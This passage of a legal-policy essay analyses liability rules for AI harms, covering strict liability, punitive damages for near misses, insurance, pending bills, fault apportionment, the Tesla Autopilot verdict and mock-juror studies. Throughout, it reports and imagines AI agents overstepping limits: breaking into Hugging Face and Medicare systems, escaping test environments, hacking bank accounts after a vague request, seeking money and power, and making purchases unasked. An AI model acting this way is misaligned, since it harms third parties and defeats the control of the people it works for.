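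Ramakrishnan thinks negligence does better here because a careful developer can escape liability, which gives it an extra reason to take care. That is true, but the extra reason may be too weak. If juries insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape an expected loss of $50 million, so it would still choose the basic one. It would choose the advanced regime only if it thought a jury was more than 60% likely to accept it as enough. With these figures, neither rule would reliably produce the safety that society would want.

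### Punitive damages for near misses

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody would be able to collect damages for them. They include human extinction, a catastrophe that shuts down the courts, and the deaths of a million people, which no plausible insurance policy could cover.

Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer had taken. For example, a release might have a 10% chance of causing a $10 million incident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the smaller incident happened, the developer would pay for that harm and also for having risked the disaster.

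1. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million, but the developer will never be able to pay for the disaster itself.
2. The smaller incident happens one time in ten, so the court has only a one in ten chance to collect.
3. The court therefore has to award $100 million in punitive damages, as well as the $10 million that the victims lost.

On average, the developer now pays for the whole risk it created. The break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for this treatment, because the known damage was modest but agents that can escape a test environment could do far worse.

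Judges could not simply adopt this idea. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, acknowledges that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Punitive damages normally punish outrageous conduct, so they would not normally apply to a careful developer. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is ten times the compensation, and a realistic one could be hundreds of times.

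It's also hard to see how a jury could tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance, even though the award would be $100 million for the first and $1 million for the second. A company that expects to pay $100 million for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly reported break-ins that outsiders might never have traced to them.

### Compulsory insurance

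A legislature could instead require developers to insure against the harm their systems might do. A fair premium would be at least $5 million a year for the agent without the safeguard and $2 million with it, so the developer would save $3 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the safeguard. Even a start-up with $10 million in assets would have this incentive. Without the insurance requirement, it would have little reason to add the safeguard, because it could lose only its $10 million to a $500 million claim.

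Insurance depends on liability, however, because a developer that doesn't owe victims compensation has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on proposals for California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

Insurers also need to know how likely a disaster is, and nobody has good figures for AI. Nuclear power had the same problem. American law requires the operator of each large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators must contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. The pool brings the total to about $16 billion, and the operators' liability stops there. A similar pool for AI companies would give each of them a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but victims of a disaster that cost much more than the pool could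 cover would have to ask Congress for help.

### Three versions of the proposal

People who want liability without fault disagree about who should pay and for what.

The narrowest version of liability without fault is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Another version is the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published as a discussion draft in October 2026. Its full title, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Some people propose the broadest version, which would treat whatever an AI system does as the act of the company that deployed it.

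| Proposal | Who pays | For which harms | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Not reasonable care, and not that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm caused by their AI agents | Not reasonable care |
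| AI's acts as the company's own | Whoever deploys the model | Anything that would be a wrong or a crime if the company had done it | Whatever the company could have argued if it had done the act itself |

#### The model bill

The model bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It exempts deployers, end users and universities, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Victims could sue as a group, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

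A legislature might find this bill easy to accept because it would rarely apply. The $500 million loss in the worked example falls below the threshold, so victims would still bear it unless the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. But the bill adds up losses over 12 months, so a long series of smaller incidents might qualify. For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute (2026) has a companion product liability bill that could also make deployers and distributors liable.

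The threshold also limits the bill to the disasters most likely to bankrupt a developer. The bill does not explicitly address Ramakrishnan's point about assets, and it would work better with compulsory insurance.

#### The CLAIM Act

Trahan's draft would cover many more victims. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The customer of the baker whose agent raided a bank account would not have to prove what the developer should have done differently. The fish farmer would probably not benefit, because the chatbot that recommended the weedkiller was answering a question rather than acting as an agent.

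The draft sensibly protects outsiders like the baker's customer, who, unlike an agent's users, did not choose the agent and cannot negotiate a lower price in return for the risk. Misuse is a harder problem. If a criminal orders an agent to break into a bank, making the developer pay no matter how careful it was would go well beyond what most courts have imposed on gun dealers.

#### The AI's acts as the company's own

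Under the broadest proposal, a court would treat the Hugging Face break-in as though OpenAI itself had carried it out. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI system had it, even if no human did. The proposal resembles Mihailis Diamantis's plan to attribute an AI system's conduct to its company, but its supporters would openly extend it to criminal law. They expect companies to invest in safeguards until fines are well below profits.

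Critics compare this to a dog bite. They argue that the owner should pay for the stitches, and perhaps for the pain too if the dog has bitten before, but that it would be absurd to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. This objection is convincing for criminal law, where a conviction is a judgment about the defendant's own conduct, but it does not count against making the owner pay.

The proposal could backfire too. A jury might well decide that software has no intent, and the company would then not be liable wherever liability requires intent. The proposal is also less strict than it sounds, because the victim still gets no compensation when an agent causes harm that would have been a blameless accident if a human had caused it.

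### Benefits the developer does not keep

The main economic objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, so they should not bear all the costs. The agent in the earlier example would lose its developer $500,000 a year under strict liability. If customers or other people also get $2 million a year in benefits they don't pay for, society gains $1.5 million a year from the agent, but strict liability would still keep it off the market.

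Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose models. He imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Making the developer pay because its model taught programming well seems plainly wrong. He also describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, the model will refuse far more often than is good for patients.

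An old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it causes should close. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack, and an English judge wrote that such a machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This argument is persuasive when the owner gets nearly all the benefit. Vaccines are different because they also protect people who do not buy them. Ramakrishnan notes that liability probably drove some vaccines off the market.

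Shavell and Weil offer a better reply: keep strict liability and subsidise useful AI separately. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine question, since the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. A subsidy for each useful answer would solve that, but no agency could administer it. He is probably right about ordinary chatbots. But the objection is much weaker for an agent that breaks into systems without being told to, because that behaviour has hardly any benefit and developers could suppress it while losing few useful tasks.

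A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but the same skills let a model find flaws in software so that its owners can fix them. Under the current *Restatement*, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, so the rule would stop applying as such models spread. Legislatures can set aside that limit, as the model bill does.

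### What happens to the evidence

In *AI's existential legal crisis*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect company lawyers to tone down public warnings about AI because victims can use those warnings in court. Strict liability should reduce the pressure to do this, because a company that has to pay whether or not it knew of a risk gains less from not knowing, and it can use what it learns to prevent the next claim.

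Ramakrishnan considers this at best a partial solution. Juries would still award punitive damages and more for pain and suffering if they saw evidence that a company knew about a danger. Weil's near-miss awards would add to that effect. Another drawback is that victims who do not have to prove fault have less reason to uncover a company's internal records, which have sometimes alerted the public and regulators to dangerous products.

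### Small firms and open models

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil considers it a strength that liability scales with the danger a company creates, so a start-up with a harmless scheduling tool should owe almost nothing. But legal fees do not depend on how dangerous a product is. A start-up that wins a case after two years may already have run out of money, while Google could easily afford the fees. The model bill avoids most of this problem by covering only a few very large developers.

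Strict liability is harder to reconcile with open models. The model bill would make a developer that publishes an AI model's weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm done with altered versions. Many developers would probably stop publishing powerful models, because they couldn't recall the copies or count on sales to pay for insurance.

That might be the right outcome for a model that could help make a bioweapon. It would be a loss if the main effect was to deprive security teams of a tool that attackers could get elsewhere. An American court would also have trouble collecting damages from a developer in China, so American users might switch to Chinese models.

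### Bills that would shield developers

Some lawmakers want less liability for developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' AI products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. NBC News reports that the bill would not protect developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct, or cover self-driving vehicles.

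Lummis says licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice. This is reasonable when a lawyer can check a citation in five minutes. It is much less reasonable when a model misreads one scan in 10,000, because only the developer sees enough scans to notice the pattern. Under Calabresi's test, the developer would pay in that case, at least if it could fix the fault more cheaply than doctors could work around it.

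Scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute have generally argued that lawmakers should target harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That approach clearly covers a fraudster who uses AI, but it offers little to someone harmed by an AI agent whose user asked for nothing wrong.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability with two alternatives. One is immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. The other is a no-fault fund that pays victims without a lawsuit. In the 1980s, the United States gave vaccine makers a liability shield and created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to compensate people who suffer certain injuries.

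A fund suits losses too small to sue over. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without asking the *Washington Post* reporter whose account it was using. No liability rule would make it worth hiring a lawyer to recover that amount. But if every developer pays the same levy, the fund gives none of them a reason to make their agents safer, so the levy would have to rise for companies whose agents keep causing losses.

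### Lawsuits or rules

The Trump administration has mostly chosen to handle AI harm through lawsuits. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

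Critics say that existing law is inadequate. Eastland notes that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Even Weil, who wants AI policy to centre on liability, argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law has to change first. The administration wants the threat of liability to keep companies careful, but has not said whether they should pay when they are not at fault or how they would cover a claim larger than their assets.

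In 1984, Shavell explained when lawsuits work better than safety rules. Lawsuits cost little when nothing goes wrong, and they suit cases where companies understand the risks better than officials do. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. AI developers know more about their models than any agency does, but the worst disasters could bankrupt them, and victims may never learn which model was involved. Lawsuits therefore look adequate for an AI agent that empties a bank account but not for one that might shut down a country's hospitals.

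Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. In 2024, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors described tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that liability alone cannot supply public goods. Research that made every company's agents safer would be an example, since the company that paid for it would avoid only its own share of the claims.

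Senators have drafted a bill that relies more on rules. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the September 2026 draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials could then act before anyone was hurt, whereas courts award damages only after harm has occurred. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, these could include California's AB 316, which stops companies from escaping liability by saying that the AI acted on its own.

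## How fault is divided among several parties

When a law makes developers pay for harm done by AI and other people were careless too, someone still has to decide how much the developers pay. Juries usually do this by assigning percentages of fault that add up to 100. This makes it easy to divide the damages, but it can give the impression that the total amount of blame is fixed.

### Whether blaming the company lightens the user's share

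Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write letters that cheat a pensioner out of $20,000, and the company behind the chatbot had already received hundreds of reports of the same trick and done nothing. If the total blame for the fraud is fixed, blaming the company reduces the swindler's share. Some people resist blaming AI companies because this seems to let criminals off lightly.

If blame were a fixed amount divided among wrongdoers, each of ten men who beat up a stranger would deserve a tenth of the blame that a lone attacker deserves, and an attacker could reduce his guilt by bringing friends. Few people who hold this view would accept those conclusions. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), while discussing people who urge others to do wrong. He thought responsibility was not like a bucket that holds less once somebody has taken some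 out.

The alternative is that each party's blame depends on what that party did, knew and could have done instead. The swindler set out to rob a pensioner, which is equally bad however good the chatbot's safeguards were. The company is to blame for ignoring the reports, and it would deserve the same criticism if there had been six swindlers instead of one.

One party's conduct can still reduce another's blame by changing what the other knew or how freely they chose. Suppose a developer falsely advertises that its agent never spends money without asking, and a user who relies on this finds that the agent has bought a car. The user bears little blame, because the advertisement gave them a good reason not to check. It would not excuse a user who had never seen it, however badly the developer behaved.

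Compensation is a fixed sum. The pensioner lost $20,000 and should not collect it twice, so each dollar the company pays her reduces her claim against the swindler by a dollar. Courts need percentages to divide the sum, but those percentages are a poor guide to how badly each party behaved. A user who is assigned 60% of the fault when one company was also careless might be assigned 40% if two companies were, even though the user did the same thing in both cases.

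### One loss under four rules

A landlord hires a handyman to move a boiler. The handyman asks the chatbot on a hardware chain's website which valve to close, follows its wrong answer without checking, and floods the building. The damage comes to $100,000, partly because the landlord had never repaired a faulty shut-off valve. A jury finds the handyman 60% at fault, the chain 30% and the landlord 10%. The handyman has no money and no insurance.

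Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The landlord receives $30,000 from the chain but cannot collect the handyman's $60,000.

Under joint and several liability, the landlord can recover the whole award from either defendant. The award is $90,000 after a deduction for the landlord's own 10% share of the fault. The chain pays all of it and gains a worthless $60,000 claim against the handyman.

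Other courts and legislatures divide the missing money among the remaining parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that American law usually does this in proportion to each party's fault. The chain was three times as much at fault as the landlord, so it takes on $45,000 of the handyman's share and pays $75,000 in total. The landlord absorbs the other $15,000.

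Contributory negligence is the harshest rule for victims because it bars them from recovering any damages if they were even slightly at fault. Most American states abandoned it decades ago, but a few, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply it.

| Rule | The chain pays | The landlord bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Sharing out the missing money | $75,000 | $25,000 |
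| Proportionate liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | $100,000 |

Many states use thresholds as a compromise. In some, a victim recovers nothing if they were at least half at fault. A victim with a $100,000 loss and solvent defendants would collect $51,000 at 49% fault and nothing at 50%. Other states make a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if its own share passes a set level, such as 51%. The chain, 30% at fault, would then owe $30,000.

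These reductions are mainly available to careless defendants. A thief generally cannot reduce the damages he owes by pointing out that the owner was careless in leaving the shop unlocked.

### Who should bear the share nobody can pay

Critics of joint and several liability usually complain that it punishes the defendant with the most money. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt on a ride at Disney World when her fiancé drove his car into the back of hers. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment making Disney pay 86% of the damages. The legislature later abolished joint and several liability.

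AI companies would often be in Disney's position, with a small share of the fault and far more money than the user. But even a 1% share means the jury thought the company's carelessness had helped cause the accident. The hardware chain could have prevented the entire flood by fixing its chatbot, so the $90,000 it would have to pay is for damage it helped cause.

Dividing the handyman's unpaid share among everyone else at fault seems the fairest of the four rules, because it treats his inability to pay as bad luck for all of them. If the landlord had done nothing wrong, the chain would pay the full loss, as under joint and several liability. In the Disney case, the company would have paid less than 7% of the loss, because the injured woman was 14 times as much at fault as the company.

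In a case of deliberate misuse such as fraud, a jury asked to compare the fraudster with a careless company will probably put nearly all the fault on the fraudster, who has usually vanished with the money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on dividing liability therefore makes a defendant who failed to protect the victim from a specific deliberate wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Without this rule, a decorator whose job included locking the door could avoid most of the liability for a burglary because the burglar was more at fault. Not all states follow the *Restatement*, and an AI company would first have to owe the victim a duty of protection.

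The result can also depend on whether the court treats separate parties as one. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. Neither figure reached the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. The court added them together because the employer was legally responsible for the employee's actions, and the combined 64% made the employer liable for the whole award.

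An AI agent cannot be assigned a share of fault, so a jury must either count the agent's behaviour as part of a person's or company's fault or leave it out. If the law treated agents like employees, the developer or deployer would automatically bear the fault for the agent's behaviour. Without such a rule, jurors decide who, if anyone, bears that fault.

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, if two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any of them.

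### A third of the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

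In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible (ifeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026) and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks that share down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

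McGee had already settled with both of them. Because Florida now uses proportionate liability in most negligence cases, Tesla did not have to cover his two-thirds of the loss. Under the old rule from the Disney case, Tesla might have owed most of the $129 million.

But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to $243 million. The jury did not divide the punitive damages between Tesla and McGee, because such damages punish a defendant for its own conduct. Under the verdict, compensation is a fixed sum to be divided, while a wrongdoer can deserve punishment regardless of what others did.

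Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did, and pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. McGee was obviously careless, and two-thirds of the fault looks like a reasonable share for a man searching the floor of a moving car. But the jury concluded that the design of Autopilot and the way Tesla introduced it had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. If Tesla gave him good reason to trust it, that lessens his blame a little, as in the case of the false advertisement about the agent's spending.

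In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) notes that before the trial Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to throw out the whole award.

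Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation, ifeng reports. OpenAI could cite that argument in its defense against Uthmeier's lawsuit over ChatGPT.

If the verdict survives, the three attorneys general want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. The effect would depend on whether the limit is calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation or from the full loss. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, so the jury's $200 million punitive award would be cut, but three times the full loss is $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

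### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

In the Tesla case, one company developed the system and sold the car. More often, a business rents AI from another company, and a court has to divide the fault between them. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that sets rules for doing this, but only for discrimination claims under state law in which an automated tool materially influenced an important decision, such as whom to hire. The law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

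Courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could be liable if the ranking is discriminatory. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot probably would not be liable if a recruiter decided on their own to paste in 200 CVs to rank, but it might be if its advertisements showed recruiters doing that.

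This is a sensible test for misuse by a business, because it ties the developer's liability to something the developer controls. It also discourages developers from promoting a use in their advertisements and disclaiming it in the small print. But it takes little account of what the developer knows. If a chatbot company learned that thousands of recruiters were using its product to rank applicants, it might escape liability under the new law as long as it had never encouraged this, though the law leaves other claims against the company intact.

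Colorado also voids any contract in which one of the two companies promises to cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination, though either can buy insurance. A large vendor therefore cannot make a small employer pay for the vendor's mistakes. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a clause that only caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees.

The law does not create any new joint and several liability, so a vendor's bankruptcy could hurt a rejected applicant just as the handyman's poverty hurt the landlord. If the applicant's loss is $50,000 and a court puts 60% of the fault on a start-up that has since closed, the employer might owe only $20,000. It would have been fairer to leave that risk with the employer, because it chose the start-up and the applicant had no part in that choice.

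### Quiggin's case for joint and several liability

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) favours joint and several liability in some AI cases. His Guardian column, *We don't need to panic about AI*, followed an OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare statistics site. In his example, a user asks a chatbot for figures on medicines in Australia, and the chatbot ends up breaching the site.

Quiggin compares blaming the agent to the excuse "the computer made a mistake", which he says was common in the 1960s until people learned to look for bad data or bad programming. He thinks either the person who typed the prompt or the company that produced the software made a mistake, and whoever did should pay. If it is impossible to tell who was at fault, both should be liable for the full loss and can divide the cost between them.

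He expects such uncertainty because engineers can often find out what an agent did but not why. They cannot inspect hundreds of billions of parameters the way they would look for a bug in an ordinary program. He also thinks an agent will try to get around safety limits. He hopes that companies that had to pay would remove abilities such as logging in with passwords and making payments, and would build powerful agents more slowly.

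The proposal would help victims, who would not lose a case just because two defendants blamed each other and nobody outside the companies could tell who was right. A company would also have a reason to keep good logs, since it would owe the full loss unless it could show that the user was at fault.

Quiggin's proposal could be unfair to users. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so the state's Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could show that he had not caused the injury. That was fair because both had fired carelessly. Someone who asks an AI agent for public statistics has done nothing careless, but under Quiggin's rule might have to pay for the damage to a hacked government website because nobody could explain the agent's behaviour.

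Quiggin also writes as though exactly one party must have made a mistake. Both may have made one, as the Miami jury found with Tesla and McGee, or neither may have, as with the hospital whose well-tested software missed a tumour. The proposal would work better if the victim first had to show that each defendant had been careless. Uncertainty about their shares of the fault would then be a good reason to make either pay in full.

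The rule for dividing fault would not have mattered in the real Medicare case, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. In an ordinary case, it could greatly affect how much the victim recovers. Australian states generally use proportionate liability when carelessness causes financial loss or property damage, so a victim there may be unable to recover the share owed by a defendant who cannot pay.

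A proposal in Lawfare would spread liability much further, by making the leading AI companies jointly cover any catastrophic damages that one of them could not afford. It is modeled on the associations through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the main reasons for it are that victims would have more money to draw on and companies would have reason to watch one another. The companies might also set up a shared insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done. A careful company could reasonably object to paying for a reckless rival's disaster, but the objection is weaker if that company benefits from its rivals' research and from a market they have all hurried to build.

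### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

All these rules require someone to decide what percentage of the fault each party bears, and in America that is often a jury. Many jurors may want to assign some of the fault to the AI system, which the law does not allow.

Earlier research, mostly about vehicles, found no simple pattern in how people blame machines. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated one shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less than the human one. A 2021 study by Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

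In a study published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the machine's share of the fault. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a diet plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI agent that deleted business files. The cases were meant to involve nobody causing harm on purpose, though participants may have read intent into them.

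Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the third and last phase, participants learned the legal rules for dividing money, and an on-screen calculator showed what their percentages would mean for the victim and the defendants.

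Of the 190 participants who answered enough comprehension questions correctly, 36% assigned the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Participants blamed the AI more often in the two cases where the deployer had helped cause the harm. How strongly they believed that everyday AI systems have minds had little relation to whether they blamed the AI.

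Three participants show what could happen next. For the leaked manuscript, all of them began by giving the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. After the AI system dropped out, they wrote:

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

When the machine could no longer be blamed, the first participant moved its entire share to the company that deployed it. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's share and cut the company's. If the leak had cost the author $100,000 and every defendant could pay, the author's compensation would be $90,000 under the first participant's figures and $75,000 under the third's.

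Participants had given the AI system some fault in 97 sets of answers. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI system's share went to the victim or the user. But that count includes people like the second participant, who kept the ratio between the three parties the same. The count is the right measure only if the deployer should be responsible for everything its AI system does, as an employer is for an employee. The researchers had not told participants that this was the law.

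A stricter measure counts only cases in which the victim or the user received a larger share of fault than simple scaling would give them. This happened in 26 of 95 sets of answers, or 27%. Even this figure may be slightly too high, because people often change their answers by a few points when asked the same question twice, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI system still included. But a change as large as the third participant's is too big to be explained this way. When the extra share goes to the user, the result resembles the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine.

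### Whether jurors bend the facts to help the victim

A rule with a threshold gives a sympathetic juror a reason to adjust the percentages. If a victim at 50% fault gets nothing, a juror who writes 49% instead could get the victim a large sum. Nguyen and colleagues expected some participants to adjust their percentages this way once they saw the calculator.

Among participants who learned about a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, where participants did not know the thresholds existed, 3 of 131 sets crossed them.

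Participants who moved a share of fault across a threshold gave reasons unrelated to money, or no reason. One reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and otherwise repeated an earlier explanation. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the figure needed to make it liable for the whole award. This participant assumed that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the story.

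The researchers conclude that a legislature could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability, already make exceptions for hazardous substances. Their results are encouraging but not conclusive, because for the rule with a 51% threshold, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 15 percentage points in findings that favour the victim.

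Some evidence from real trials also suggests that jurors pay attention to thresholds. In a 2012 article, Eli Best and John Donohue compared states where victims who are mostly at fault get nothing with states where their compensation is only reduced. Juries in the stricter states were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault. The states differ in other ways, so the threshold may not explain the difference.

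Joint and several liability would help a victim when the machine's share of fault moves to a user with no money, but not when it moves to the victim, as it did in 40 of the 97 sets of answers. In 17 of those 40, the user's share also rose. It would be simpler for judges to tell jurors to count an AI system's behaviour as part of the deployer's or developer's conduct, at least where the law makes that company responsible for it.

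### Adding a developer to the story

Jurors have to make their percentages add up to 100, so assigning more fault to one party means assigning less to another. Carro and Lagnado removed that constraint in five experiments, published in March 2026 as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They asked British and American participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so a participant could give every party 90 or every party 10.

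In the basic story, Henry Brown asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacked into hundreds of bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses and had been better able to foresee them.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself.

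| What Brown did | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to break into the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money | 50 | 74 |
| Mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign | 49 | 73 |

Most people would expect the change between the first two rows, since Brown committed a crime in one and made a vague request in the other. The last row is stranger, because participants blamed Brown about as much as when he had asked for money, even though he had only talked about his hopes and the AI decided by itself that it wanted money and power. Perhaps they thought someone had to be held responsible for the robbery, and Brown was the only human in the story.

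The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack the bank, the human received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. This supports the view that people can blame a machine heavily and still hold humans to a higher standard.

In the fourth experiment, the story also mentioned the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown made his vague request, and the company had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. In the other, Brown ordered the hacking, and the company had found the danger but released the system anyway to beat its competitors. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, although it was the party furthest from the crime.

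Ratings for Brown fell when the story included a developer. The drop was clearer when Brown had only asked for money, even though the new story also said he had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him. Ratings for the AI barely changed, so the developer's share of the blame did not come out of the AI's, and participants were not treating blame as a strictly fixed sum. But they seemed to hold one human less responsible when another was also to blame, which would benefit the swindler.

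A more charitable explanation is that learning the company had skipped its tests may have persuaded participants that an ordinary user could not have known about the danger, which would be a good reason to blame Brown less. Carro and Lagnado also compared people recruited for different experiments, which weakens the comparison. The average age was about 38 in the group without a developer and 46 in the group with one.

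Brown's lower blame in the fifth experiment is harder to justify. The experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Brown's request was as vague as before and nobody new had done anything wrong, yet his average blame fell from 50 to 28 and his rating as a cause from 51 to 25. A lawyer defending a user could exploit this by describing each component of the AI system separately, but that would be a poor reason for a jury to let the user off.

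### What online ratings can tell a court

In experiments like these, researchers can change one fact, such as whether the AI chose the method, and keep the rest of the story the same, which is impossible in real trials because no two lawsuits are that similar. The experiments are therefore useful for spotting mistakes that jurors might make and for testing a judge's instruction before anyone relies on it in court.

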